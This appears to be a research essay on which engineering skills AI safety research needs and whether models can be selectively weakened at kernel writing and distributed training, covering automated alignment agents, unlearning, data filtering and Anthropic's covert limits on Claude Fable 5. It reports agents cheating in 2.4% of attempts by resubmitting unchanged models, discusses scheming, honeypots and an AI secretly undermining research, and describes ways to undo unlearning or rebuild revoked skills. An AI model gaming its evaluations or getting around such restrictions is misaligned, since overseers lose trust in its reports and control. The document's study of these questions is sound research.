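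One of the most demanding published interpretability projects is the sparse autoencoder that Gao and colleagues trained at OpenAI. They ran text through GPT-4, recorded its activations at one layer, and trained the autoencoder to rebuild those activations from a few active features. They then had to check the result, for example by putting the rebuilt activations back into GPT-4 and measuring how much worse its predictions became. They needed custom kernels only because the autoencoder was so large.

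Evaluating a model's behaviour doesn't require training any models. Petri, an open-source auditing tool, has one language model, the auditor, play a user who tries to draw bad behaviour out of another. Chen, Wen and Kirchner used it in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026) to check models for problems such as deception. For each problem, they wrote a brief that told the auditor what to look for and asked it to invent a new scenario. They also wrote a rubric for scoring the worst behaviour in the conversation from 1 to 10. On the jailbreak rubric, a clear refusal scores 1 and concrete help with a harmful request scores 8 to 10.

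The remaining work is mostly running many conversations reliably. In tests on two larger models, the team audited 567 trained versions with 548 conversations each, about 310,000 in total, and the standard serving system vLLM was enough for this. The team also had to reject models whose answers were too short or repetitive, because a model that has broken down and produces babble misleadingly scores as harmless.

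Post-training a model to be honest takes more steps. One human researcher in the same study proposed a recipe for Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model that often drops a correct answer when a user pressures it. The recipe starts with about 1,000 science questions and keeps those that the model consistently answers correctly. It then adds pressure, such as a claim that everyone disagrees, and mostly keeps the prompts on which the model gives in. The model is trained to give the same honest answers that it gave to the plain questions, after simple rules filter out refusals and vague answers. Some examples include pressure towards the correct answer, so that the model doesn't just learn to contradict people.

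The final dataset has about 1,000 examples, and fine-tuning takes a few minutes with LoRA, a method that freezes the model and trains a small number of added parameters. This doesn't require writing a kernel, but knowing something about kernels helps. The recipe specifies the slower standard attention code because faster kernels skip one of Gemma's calculations, and skipping it would corrupt the training.

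Research on whether weak models can supervise strong ones, such as the experiment that Anthropic published in April, needs at least three results: the weak model's own score, the strong model's score with weak supervision, and a ceiling from training the strong model on correct answers. They combine into one measure:

share of the gap closed = (new method − weak model) / (ceiling − weak model)

This research depends on careful tuning. Suppose the weak model gets 60% of questions right, the new method 72% and the ceiling 80%. The method closes 12 of the 20 points, or 60% of the gap. But if the researcher chooses a bad learning rate for the ceiling run and it reaches only 75%, the same method appears to close 80% of the gap.

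### Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

Chen and colleagues' main experiment provides more detail, because AI agents did the research and documented every method they tried. The agents used Claude Opus 4.8 and worked on open models with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each team of five agents tried to fix one of ten failures. The table shows how far the best method closed the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score.

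| Failure | What the model does wrong | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | States something false under pressure when it has the right answer | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in a document or a tool's output | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Helps with a harmful request that the user has disguised | 67% |
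| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions to gain an advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives up the truth to agree with the user | 26% |

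The agents could change almost anything about how the model trained. They read the literature, chose a training method, built the data and wrote the code. Each attempt had one H200 GPU for about 30 minutes, and a team worked for up to 48 hours. The agents weren't allowed to train on test questions or copy answers from a stronger model, and a separate Claude model checked their code for violations before it ran.

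Each failure had three to five tests, and the score was the geometric mean of the gaps closed. A method that closes 80% of the gap on one test and 20% on another scores √(0.8 × 0.2) = 40%. A method that makes no progress on one of the tests scores zero. This rewards methods that change the behaviour in general. When the team scored agents on only one prompt injection test, the best method closed 71% of the gap on that test but did slightly worse than the original model on a second test and barely better on a third.

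The team also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, maths or ability to follow instructions. But each check used only 200 to 300 questions, so a method could lower a score by about 11 points and still pass. Scores for following instructions fell with all ten of the best methods, and by 9.5 to 12 points with five of them. A more cautiously titled version of the paper, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), describes the methods more fairly, claiming only that they "largely" preserve general capability.

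The improvements carried over to new situations. For all ten failures, the top method beat the original model on a test the agents had never seen. The methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, and the trained models were safer in nearly all the Petri audits.

### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 human researchers, who had worked in AI safety for 2.5 years on average. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and each researcher had up to eight hours per idea. The team implemented the ideas and tested them the same way as the agents' methods.

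The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent costs about $4 an hour to run, so five agents would cost about $130 over that time, not counting the GPUs. The human researchers earned $150 an hour, or $1,200 for a full eight hours.

The paper acknowledges that the comparison favored the agents, which could run their ideas, see what went wrong and try again, while the human researchers couldn't. The agents' result is also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so some of it is luck. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the capability checks and scored above zero, but that may reflect how often untested training recipes fail more than the quality of the ideas. For deception, the best human idea and the agents' best method took the same basic approach, training the model to give its own honest answer despite pressure.

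The team also gave each of the 30 human ideas to a new group of agents as a starting point. These groups did about as well as 30 others that chose their own direction. Today's agents may therefore need little help finding a method once people have chosen the problem and the tests.

### From small models to a production model

In two further runs, agents worked on ten safety problems at once, using open models with 32 and 72 billion parameters. Each run used twelve agents with eight H100s each for a week, or about 16,000 GPU-hours. On a slightly different score, the best methods the team accepted closed 22% and 39% of the gap. The team rejected higher-scoring methods because nearly all of them made the models refuse more harmless requests.

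In an early test on a production model, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to improve an unfinished version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. It closed 65% of the safety gap in about 60 hours, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8, which went through Anthropic's full alignment training. Sonnet 5 needed only about 2,400 training examples. It wasn't allowed to change the training method, so it could do this without knowing how to build a system that trains a frontier model.

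These results all cover failures that researchers already know how to measure. An agent can't optimize against a failure that has no test, and some dangerous failures may be too new or too rare to have one. The study also didn't check whether the improvements survive later reinforcement learning on other tasks. The agents cheated in 2.4% of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged model to try for a luckier score. None of those attempts became a reported result, but Chen and colleagues note that the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

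### The skills that the agents used

Post-training was the skill the agents used most, as one would expect from the task. About 56% of their methods used ordinary fine-tuning on example answers, and 28% trained on preferences between pairs of answers. In another 14%, the model learned from a copy of itself. Only two methods used reinforcement learning, because half an hour on one GPU is rarely enough for it. About a quarter of the methods also edited the model's activations, a technique from interpretability.

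Building small datasets was just as important. The agents used templates in 94% of their methods and the target model's own answers in 74%. They often wrote filters to remove bad examples or created pairs of examples that differed in only one respect. Typical dataset sizes ranged from about 300 examples for social bias to 2,800 for hallucination.

The choice of training method can matter more than the data. In one experiment on sycophancy, agents that could build any data but had to use ordinary fine-tuning closed only 4.5% of the gap. Agents that could also train the model to match the word probabilities of a frozen copy of itself closed 18.7%, and agents with no restrictions closed 26.4%. Each setup had only one run, so the exact numbers are uncertain, but the differences are large. A model that could only follow a standard fine-tuning tutorial would probably have done much worse.

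Faster training code might not have helped much. For most failures, methods that used more training data didn't score higher, so there was little to gain from fitting more data into the half hour. Faster code would also have allowed more attempts, but the agents typically reached about 80% of their final score in the first quarter of a run. The published breakdown doesn't cover whether any agent wrote a kernel, though they had little reason to.

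None of these post-training skills are specific to safety. If the team replaced its deception tests with maths tests, the same agents could use the same methods to make a model better at maths. Post-training skill speeds up capabilities research, but it is also among the skills that safety researchers need most.

### Do the two fields share their bottlenecks?

If safety and capabilities research need many of the same skills, one alternative to weakening models is to improve the skills that safety research needs and AI companies neglect. Greenblatt and Stastny propose this in Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (February 2026). They write that AI systems would need to be able to automate AI research before people could hand safety research over to them, but would also need good judgement on messy conceptual questions, foresight about safety problems and sound strategy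 when feedback is poor.

AI companies will improve some of these skills anyway because doing so is profitable. Greenblatt and Stastny want extra work on the others, so that AI systems can take over safety research before they reach more dangerous levels of ability. Less capable systems are also less likely to scheme, meaning to secretly work against their developers. The proposal could speed up AI progress in general, and Greenblatt and Stastny accept that some of this may be unavoidable.

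Whether a model needs to automate AI research depends on how much work people want to hand over to it. Greenblatt and Stastny envision systems that do virtually all the work of building safer and more capable successors, which would require knowing how to train large models. Chen and colleagues' agents did useful safety work with much less know-how. Redwood Research points out that an AI system doesn't have to be superhuman at every subtask if its strengths can make up for its weaknesses. Greenblatt and Stastny also expect that, compared with capabilities research, this kind of safety work gains more from extra thinking than from extra computing. A model that is mediocre at writing kernels might therefore still be a very good safety researcher.

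There is a stronger case that safety research depends on conceptual judgement. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis and colleagues (2026) point out that nobody can measure alignment directly, so researchers use stand-ins such as honesty tests and have to interpret the results. Errors in interpretation can be systematic and go unnoticed. Training AI systems on human feedback doesn't solve the problem, since people may approve of a wrong answer.

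The success of Chen and colleagues' agents doesn't refute this, because people had already made many of the hard judgements. They chose the ten failures and decided what would count as an improvement. Before accepting a test, they read about 25 of its questions and 25 model answers to check that it measured the right behaviour.

But better research judgement would speed up capabilities research too, because every field needs it. The agents in the six-day test by researchers at Princeton and elsewhere lacked it. *Anti-Slop Interventions?*, an essay on AI work that looks good but isn't, suggests that if such work is more likely than scheming to lead to disaster, the interests of capabilities and alignment research converge.

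This overlap probably isn't complete. Capabilities researchers can usually tell more easily whether an idea worked, so they need less conceptual judgement. Skill at philosophy, for example, seems more useful for deciding what it means for an AI system to be aligned than for lowering a model's loss. Skill at choosing experiments seems about equally useful for both kinds of research.

It may also be hard to improve only the kind of reasoning that safety research needs. Training models on logic problems has raised their scores on unrelated maths tests. Asking a model to think step by step began as a prompting technique, but it helped with many kinds of task and later inspired new training methods. These examples involve general reasoning, so they don't show that narrower skills also transfer to other tasks. But judging research that has no clear right answer seems closer to general reasoning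 than to a narrow skill. A good counterexample would be a training method that made a model much better at judging safety research but no better at judging capabilities research.

Lack of ability may not be the main thing that stops people from handing safety research to AI. People also have to trust the results, and current models still flatter users and sometimes cheat. Greenblatt and Stastny mostly treat scheming as a separate problem and assume it has been solved. If trust is the harder part, it might be better to work on honesty directly, which probably speeds up capabilities research less. It would still speed it up somewhat, because an honest research assistant is useful to capabilities researchers too.

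A skill can also speed up most safety work more than it speeds up capabilities research and still favor capabilities research overall. Suppose that safety research and the next dangerous capability each need ten years at today's pace. Four of the safety years go to work that AI can't speed up, such as negotiating an international agreement. A new skill then makes the other six years of safety work go four times faster and all the capabilities work go twice as fast. Safety research now takes 4 + 6/4 = 5.5 years, and capabilities research takes five. The skill's differential effect is ln(2) − ln(10/5.5), or about 0.10, which slightly favors capabilities research.

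There is therefore a strong case that research judgement and everyday skills such as post-training and debugging are bottlenecks for both safety and capabilities research. The case is much weaker for skills in writing kernels and managing very large training runs.

### How much safety research uses each skill

The verdicts in the table apply to safety research in general, but a safety team at a frontier company may need more large-scale engineering. "Measured" means Chen and colleagues counted how often their agents used the skill. These counts come from one study of post-training, so they may not hold for other safety work. "Judged" means the verdict rests on individual projects and reasoning about what they need.

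| Skill | Main safety uses | Do standard tools suffice? | Use | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing GPU kernels | Very large sparse autoencoders | Almost always | Little | Judged |
| Distributed training | Studying large models, testing methods at full size | Usually, except at frontier scale | Some | Judged |
| Architecture search | Designing interpretability tools | Mostly | Little | Judged |
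| Hyperparameter tuning | Comparing methods fairly | Yes, for small runs | Some | Judged |
| Large-scale data processing | Filtering pretraining data | Usually, except at frontier scale | Some | Judged |
| Building small datasets | Post-training against a known failure | No, each failure needs its own examples and filters | Heavy | Measured |
| Post-training | Making models more honest or harder to misuse | For common methods, but choosing the right one takes skill | Heavy | Measured |
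| Reading and editing activations | Interpretability, monitoring, some post-training | Mostly | Some | Measured |
| Running existing models | Audits, monitoring, generating training data | Yes | Heavy | Judged |
| Building evaluations | Measuring failures and checking for side effects | For running tests, but not for designing them | Heavy | Judged |
| Debugging | All experiments | No | Heavy | Judged |
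| Experiment design | Choosing what to test and working out what the results mean | No | Heavy | Judged |

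## Can a model be made weak at some engineering skills and stay strong at others?

Researchers have removed knowledge of individual subjects, such as biology, from language models with fairly little damage to their other abilities. No published experiment appears to have removed an AI research skill, such as writing kernels, and measured the effect on the model's safety work. The available evidence concerns how skills relate to one another and how well removal works for other subjects.

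### Do skills come apart?

Models that are strong at one skill tend to be strong at others. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto compared dozens of open models on standard benchmarks. A single underlying factor, roughly general ability, explained about 80% of the variation in scores. Only one of the benchmarks tested programming, so the result doesn't show how closely a model's skill at one kind of programming is related to its skill at another.

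The correlation between engineering skills doesn't prove that they depend on each other. Developers usually train larger models on more data of every kind, so knowledge of biology and knowledge of history also rise together. Yet developers can remove much of a model's knowledge of biology without losing its knowledge of history.

Experiments that change a model's training data are better evidence. For *To Code, or Not To Code?* (2024), Viraat Aryabumi and colleagues pretrained models with and without code. Adding code improved programming most, by up to twelvefold, but it also improved reasoning in ordinary language by up to 8.2% and world knowledge by up to 4.2%.

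Training a model on a narrow task can also have unexpected effects on its other behavior. The *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes models that gave malicious advice on unrelated topics after researchers fine-tuned them to write insecure code.

For kernels, the closest evidence comes from METR, which fine-tuned GPT-4o on 1,200 kernel solutions and brought it almost level with a stronger model. The comparison covered only kernel tasks, so it doesn't show how fine-tuning affected GPT-4o's other skills.

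Raising one skill is also much easier than lowering it without lowering others. Suppose a model scores 60 on both kernel tasks and interpretability coding, the programming needed to read and edit a model's activations. General coding and reasoning account for the whole interpretability score but only 45 of the kernel points. The other 15 come from knowledge and practice specific to GPUs.

Training on kernels can add to the 15 points that are specific to GPUs without changing the 45 that come from general ability. But to halve the kernel score, a developer would have to remove all 15 specific points and a third of the 45 general ones. Losing a third of its general ability would also cut the model's interpretability score from 60 to 40. If 35 of the kernel points were specific to GPUs, the developer could halve the score without reducing general ability. Nobody has measured how much of a real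 model's kernel score is specific to GPUs.

### Selectivity

Selectivity measures how well a method hits its target and spares the rest:

selectivity = share of the targeted skill lost ÷ share of the skills to be kept that is lost

If a model's kernel score falls from 60 to 30 (a 50% drop) and its interpretability-coding score falls from 60 to 54 (a 10% drop), the selectivity is 50% / 10% = 5. In the example where the interpretability score fell to 40, the selectivity is 50% / 33% = 1.5. A model that gets equally worse at everything has a selectivity of 1, and a developer could get that result by releasing a smaller model.

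A method can have high selectivity even if it removes little. A kernel score that falls from 60 to 57 while interpretability falls from 60 to 59.4 also gives 5. The ratio becomes unreliable when the collateral loss is close to zero, because a tiny measurement error then changes it enormously.

Multiple-choice tests need a correction for guessing. With four options, random guessing scores 25% on average, so a fall from 60% to 30% removes 30 of the 35 points above chance, or 86%.

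### Leaving out practice tasks

The simplest method is to leave certain tasks out of reinforcement learning. A developer would remove the practice environments that reward faster kernels or faster training code and train on the rest as usual. This needs no new technique and probably does little harm to other skills.

Leaving out the kernel tasks can only remove what they would have added. In the invented example, that is at most 15 points, and probably fewer, since some knowledge of GPUs comes from pretraining. Rathi and Radford (2026) argue in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that pretraining gives models abilities almost indiscriminately, and that post-training mostly turns these into a usable form. If so, a model trained without the kernel tasks would still know how GPUs work. It would also practise compiling, testing and debugging on its other coding tasks. The argument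 about pretraining may be weaker for frontier models, because their developers now spend heavily on reinforcement learning.

No one seems to have published a comparison of how much kernel skill a model loses when its developer leaves kernel tasks out of training. A company that trains its own frontier model could find out fairly easily by leaving them out of one experimental run. METR's result suggests that fine-tuning could then restore much of the lost skill.

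### Filtering the pretraining data

A developer can also remove a subject from the model's training text. The developer labels a sample of the text, trains a small classifier on the labels, runs it over the whole dataset and removes whatever scores above a threshold. This can remove entire pages (document filtering) or only the relevant words (token filtering).

The difference matters because models learn from fragments. OpenAI trained its early language model GPT-2 on English web pages, but the model still picked up some French from phrases quoted in them.

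Rathi and Radford compared the two kinds of filtering by trying to remove medicine while keeping biology. They used sparse autoencoder features from an existing model to mark the medical words in a sample of text, and trained a classifier with 224 million parameters to find such words elsewhere. One version of token filtering let the new model read the marked words but not learn to predict them, and the other replaced the words with a placeholder.

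The team trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. In the largest, document filtering reduced medical ability to the level an unfiltered model reaches with about a thirtieth of the computing. Replacing the words reduced it to the level reached with about one seven-thousandth of the computing. The computing needed for efficient training usually grows with the square of a model's size, so one seven-thousandth corresponds to a model with about 20 million parameters. This is smaller than any model in the main comparison, so the exact fraction is probably extrapolated.

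On two medical exams, the filtered models did little better than guessing. Their scores in other sciences and the humanities barely changed, but token filtering slightly lowered their biology scores.

The filtering also became more effective as the models grew. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) reports the same trend in models of up to 5 billion parameters. It suggests that a small model improves at any subject mostly by learning how language works in general, which it can do from other text. A larger model has already learned that, so more of its progress depends on text about the subject itself.

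When Rathi and Radford randomly flipped even a small share of the labels, filtering became much less effective. Lowering the threshold to catch more medical text helped, but made the models somewhat worse at everything.

Deciding what to label is a further problem for engineering skills. Rathi and Radford's classifier finds text about a subject, which may differ from the text that makes a model good at it. A filter for GPU kernel writing could easily find GPU code, chip manuals and papers on FlashAttention. But a model could also learn much of what it needs to write kernels from ordinary C++ programs, linear algebra textbooks and discussions of slow code. If those stay in the training data, the model would keep part of the skill, but removing them would make it worse at the programming that safety researchers need.

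Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) faced a similar choice in *Beyond Data Filtering* when they removed biology knowledge from a model trained on Wikipedia. A weak filter dropped only the biology articles, while a strict one also dropped articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. The strict filter removed more biology knowledge but did more harm to the model's knowledge of the neighbouring subjects.

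Bengio and colleagues report some emerging evidence that filtering works better against complex behaviours, such as helping to develop weapons, than against simple ones, such as producing offensive text. Kernel writing is complex, so this is a mildly encouraging sign that filtering could weaken it.

Filtering can also conflict directly with safety research. Rathi and Radford suggest that developers could filter out text about honeypots, which are tests that give an AI system an apparent chance to misbehave without being caught. This might make a model worse at scheming, but would probably also make it worse at designing honeypots.

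### Unlearning a trained model

Unlearning starts with a finished model and changes its parameters until it loses the targeted knowledge. One widely used method is Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, or RMU. It scrambles the model's activations on text about the target and keeps them the same on other text. Training minimises:

loss = ‖a(target text) − c·u‖² + α·‖a(other text) − a₀(other text)‖²

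Here a is the activations at a chosen layer, a₀ is their value before unlearning, u is a fixed random direction, c sets how far to push the activations along u, and α sets how strongly to protect everything else.

*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested RMU and eight other unlearning methods on three open models. On the 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5, RMU cut the score on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology, from 83.2% to 44.1%. The score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, stayed at 82.4%.

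But the knowledge came back when the team fine-tuned the unlearned model on 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions with the life-science material removed. Its WMDP-Bio score rose to 78.3%. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples reversed unlearning. Filtered models need more training to recover. Among Rathi and Radford's largest models, the one with medical words replaced needed 13 times as much medical text to catch up as one that had unlearned medicine through RMU, while the one trained on filtered documents needed only 1.5 times as much.

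Some unlearning methods also do damage that hardly shows up on a knowledge test. When Jin and colleagues used a method called gradient difference to remove cybersecurity knowledge from Qwen3.5, its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, fell only from 82.4% to 78.6%, but its score on school maths problems fell from 85.8% to zero. The maths problems require several steps of written reasoning, as does most research engineering. A developer who checked an unlearned model only with multiple-choice questions could miss that it had become useless for safety work.

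*What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* (2026) comes closer to engineering by trying to make models forget function calls that software libraries have replaced. Gradient ascent, which trains a model to be worse on the target and does nothing to protect other knowledge, cut the score for outdated calls in one library from 34.3 to 2.4. It also cut the score for current calls from 10.7 to 1.1, a selectivity of about 1. Gradient difference, which adds some protection, cut the outdated score to 6.3 and raised the current one to 25.0. A model can therefore lose some programming knowledge without losing closely related knowledge, at least when both consist of specific function names.

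Removing specific data from a model is still far from removing a skill. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that most unlearning research targets specific data, although in practice people may also want to remove abstract things such as faulty reasoning patterns or unsafe skills.

### Confining knowledge to removable weights

Unlearning is difficult partly because the same parameters serve many purposes. Some newer methods therefore direct the targeted knowledge into a separate part of the model that the developer can later remove.

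Shilov and colleagues do this during pretraining. They reserve a small part of each layer for the target, and then treat three kinds of text differently:

- Text labelled as belonging to the target updates only the reserved parameters.
- Text labelled as safe passes through the model with the reserved part switched off, so the rest learns to work without it.
- Unlabelled text updates everything.

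After training, they set the reserved parameters to zero.

The method tolerates missed examples because of how it treats unlabelled text. In a small model trained on English and Spanish stories, the team left 144 million tokens of Spanish unlabelled. After they removed the part of the model reserved for Spanish, it knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it, or 0.7% as many. Once the reserved part had begun to learn Spanish, further Spanish text mostly changed that part, even without a label. This would be useful for kernels, since fragments of GPU code appear in many kinds of pages.

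The Wikipedia experiment used a 254-million-parameter model. The reserved part was one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 other units in each layer. Restoring the model's biology knowledge by fine-tuning took 92 million tokens of biology text, the same as for a model trained with the strict filter. A model that had unlearned biology through RMU needed 13 million. The model with the reserved part also learned everything else more slowly, a slowdown equivalent to wasting 5–6% of the training compute.

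Roland and colleagues use separate add-on modules, so that one training run can produce versions with different subjects removed. One of their four removable subjects is the programming language Lisp, which they chose to represent specialised code. This is the closest any of these experiments comes to removing an engineering skill, but it is still quite far from that. The 800-million-parameter model was trained on 60 times as much code in other languages as in Lisp, so it could learn to program even without its Lisp module. Removing knowledge of Lisp's brackets and function names is also much easier than removing the ability to make code fast.

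They measure lost ability by the point in training at which the full model was equally good. In a 200-million-parameter model trained with their improved procedure, removal reduced ability in the target subjects to the full model's level after 69% of its training. Ability in the remaining subjects together stayed at the 99% level. The 69% figure is an average across the target subjects, so the figure for Lisp may be higher or lower. If Lisp was typical, removing it had a fairly modest effect at this size.

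The method has a setting for how often text on a removable subject may also update the shared parameters. On a dataset of children's stories, raising it from never to always improved the main model from 90% to 97% on this measure, but also raised what remained of the removed subjects from 69% to 89%. The more a model's general abilities benefit from a subject, the more of that subject survives removal. Roland and colleagues warn that there may be no method that can cleanly separate a target from skills worth keeping when the two overlap heavily.

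Both of these methods require pretraining a new model. Jin and colleagues' method, REX, works on an existing mixture-of-experts model:

1. In each layer, find the eight experts that hazardous text uses much more than ordinary text does.
2. Add a copy of each as a new expert, and weaken the originals.
3. Continue training, so that hazardous text updates only the new experts and ordinary text updates only the old ones. At the same time, train the model to send hazardous text to the new experts.
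4. Delete the new experts, then use a light version of RMU to clean up what remains.

On Qwen3.5, this lowered the WMDP-Bio score from 83.2% to 32.4% and the MMLU score from 82.4% to 77.2%. That 5.2-point MMLU drop is relative to the original model. The paper's abstract gives a change of less than 3 points, which compares the model with and without the new experts. After further training on 250 million tokens, the WMDP-Bio score rose only to 42.8%.

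The table shows these results as selectivity, corrected for guessing. Results after further training are measured against the original model given the same further training.

| Method and stage | Hazardous biology lost | General knowledge lost | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU, at first | 67% | 0% | Undefined |
| RMU, after further training | 10% | 0.35% | 28 |
| REX, at first | 87% | 9% | 10 |
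| REX, after further training | 70% | 6% | 11 |

RMU has the higher selectivity even though it removed almost nothing, and its loss of general knowledge is small enough to be due to chance. A developer would first have to set a minimum targeted loss, then compare selectivity only among the methods that reach it.

REX's advantage after further training depends on how the team did that training. They put the deleted experts back, trained the whole model, and then deleted the experts again, so the experts could absorb any hazardous knowledge that returned. An outsider who retrained the released model wouldn't have those experts, so this result doesn't show how well the removal would resist a deliberate attack. The result is more relevant to a company that keeps its model's weights private and continues to train the model.

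The results also varied between models. On Intern-S2, another open model, the hazardous score rose from 29.6% back to 55.0%. The losses in general knowledge were mostly in related subjects. Ten biology and health subjects make up 15% of MMLU's questions but accounted for 57–75% of the decline. If engineering skills behave similarly, removing kernel writing would mainly harm related kinds of programming, including some that safety researchers use every day.

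REX worked well on cybersecurity, which overlaps more with programming. On Qwen3.5, the WMDP-Cyber score fell from 57.6% to 28.2% and was still 27.3% after further training, while MMLU fell by only 1.7 points at first. On Gemma 4, a Google model, the maths score initially fell from 71.4% to 53.6% but recovered to 69.9%. None of the general tests involved writing a program, so the experiment doesn't show whether the models could still code, which matters most for research engineering.

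### Why engineering skills may be harder to remove

Most of these experiments remove facts. A model that has never read which gene makes a virus more dangerous usually can't work it out by reasoning. Writing kernels also requires facts, such as the names of a chip's instructions, but much of it follows from general principles. A model that understands matrix multiplication and knows that main memory is slow could reinvent tiling.

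A user can also supply the missing knowledge in a prompt. Shilov and colleagues expect their method to be vulnerable to this, as data filtering was in earlier tests. Chip makers publish long programming manuals to help people write fast code, and anyone can put the manuals in a prompt. In Li and colleagues' tests, written explanations of the experts' kernel designs brought Claude Opus 4.8 almost level with the experts. But Opus 4.8 was already a competent kernel writer, and a weakened model might be less able to use the explanations.

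Deployed agents may also find help in their files. *OBLIVION* (2026) examines whether an agent can use leftover scripts, memory entries and records of earlier tasks to rebuild a skill that its operator has revoked. A research agent with access to a company's code would find plenty of working kernels to copy.

Trial and error can make up for a lot as well. Suppose weakening a model cuts its chance of writing a fast, correct kernel from 30% per attempt to 3%. That is a selective loss of 90%. But an agent that can test its kernels against a timer may make 100 attempts. If the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success is:

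1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰ = 95%

Real attempts aren't independent, because a model that misunderstands something tends to repeat the mistake. Even so, a test that allows only one attempt would greatly overstate how weak the model is in practice.

The same calculation suggests that a weakened model might stay weak for longer at distributed training, where it would get fewer attempts because each one takes longer and uses many GPUs. With 15 attempts, the weakened model would succeed 37% of the time and the original 99.5%. Experience also matters more here, since engineers have to guess which change will help before starting an expensive run. But an agent can often avoid the hard parts altogether by using an existing training framework.

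Weakening a model at hyperparameter tuning would achieve little, because free search software can do much of that work. Weakening it at data processing would also make it worse at helping safety researchers write filters. Kernel writing and distributed training therefore look like the most sensible skills to target in a first experiment.

### An experiment that would settle the question

The experiment needs a model good enough at research engineering that a loss of skill can be measured. Most of the models in the filtering studies are far too small to write useful kernels. Open models with around 30 billion parameters would probably work, since Qwen3.8-27B did well in HPCAgent-Bench and Jin and colleagues have used REX on models of about this size.

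Researchers could start with RMU and REX, which work on an existing model, and replace the hazardous biology texts with a collection of GPU code, manuals and discussions. Data filtering and the other removable-weight methods require pretraining from scratch. Training a 27-billion-parameter model on 2 trillion tokens takes about 3.2 × 10²³ operations, or roughly 230,000 H100-hours at 40% utilization. A frontier company could afford several such runs, but most academic groups couldn't. Leaving out practice tasks would take less compute to test, since versions with and without the tasks could start from the same pretrained model.

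Two comparison models would help to interpret the results. One would have an unrelated programming subject of similar size removed, such as web design, to show how much damage the removal process itself causes. The other would be a generally weaker model with the same kernel score as the selectively weakened model. If the generally weaker model did equally well at safety work, the selective method would have no advantage.

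Researchers would then test every model on kernels, distributed training and the programming that safety researchers rely on most, including interpretability code, fine-tuning, evaluations and debugging. They would test the targeted skills under several conditions:

- with one attempt and no outside help
- with chip manuals and working examples in the prompt
- with a timer and hundreds of attempts
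- after fine-tuning on about 1,200 good kernels

The fine-tuning test matters mainly for models whose weights are public or whose developer lets customers fine-tune them. Manuals and repeated attempts matter for almost any model that can run code.

The tests of the skills to be kept need to be much larger than those of the targeted skills. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change in success rate from p₁ to p₂ at the usual 5% significance level, each model needs roughly this many tasks:

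tasks = 7.84 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

Detecting a fall in the success rate on kernel tasks from 60% to 30% takes about 40 tasks, while detecting a fall in interpretability coding from 60% to 54% takes about 1,060. Giving both models the same tasks would reduce these numbers, but a typical benchmark with a few dozen tasks could still easily miss a loss that mattered to safety researchers. Researchers testing a removal method should also run it several times, because two runs may do different amounts of damage.

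Selective weakening would look practical for kernel skill if the weakened model still lost half of that skill when it had manuals and a timer, but lost less than 5% of its safety-relevant skills. If a manual in the prompt restored most of the lost kernel skill, the method would inconvenience casual users but do little to slow a capabilities team.

Benchmark tasks can't fully represent research, so the last step would be a randomised trial comparing the full and weakened models on real safety projects, including at least one that needs a custom kernel.

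## What happened when Anthropic limited Claude Fable 5's help with building language models?

Another way to limit help with research engineering is to leave the skill in the model and restrict the requests that can use it. Anthropic tried this with Claude Fable 5, which it released to the public on 9 June 2026. A small group of vetted partners got Claude Mythos 5, which has the same parameters but fewer safeguards. On page 13 of the 319-page *System Card* (2026) for the two models, Anthropic announced that it would limit Fable 5's help with developing frontier language models.

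### What Anthropic announced

Anthropic gave three examples of restricted work: pretraining pipelines, distributed training infrastructure, and machine-learning accelerator design (GPUs and similar chips). It worried about speeding up AI development in general, and particularly about helping other developers build systems as risky as its own without comparable safeguards, though it said it was uncertain how severe these risks were. Its terms of service already banned using Claude to build competing models, but that ban does little to stop the developers most willing to break it.

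Another benefit of the limit, according to Anthropic's assessment of alignment risk, is that it gives other frontier developers less reason to use Fable 5 for their research. If Claude secretly worked against its users, it could do the most damage by undermining that research.

Fable 5 also had visible limits on cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training another model on Fable's answers). When a classifier flagged a request in one of these areas, the user got a notification and the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead, which is called fallback.

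The limit on language-model development worked differently. Under the card's original wording, quoted in Willison (2026), *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, Fable 5 would still answer these requests itself, but less effectively, and users would not see the change. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations. Anthropic revised the card two days later.

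### How to weaken a model while it runs

Anthropic named three methods as examples. One is prompt modification, which changes the text the model receives, for instance by adding an instruction to keep the answer general. Another is parameter-efficient fine-tuning (LoRA, for example), which trains a small set of extra parameters that the developer can switch on for some requests and off for others.

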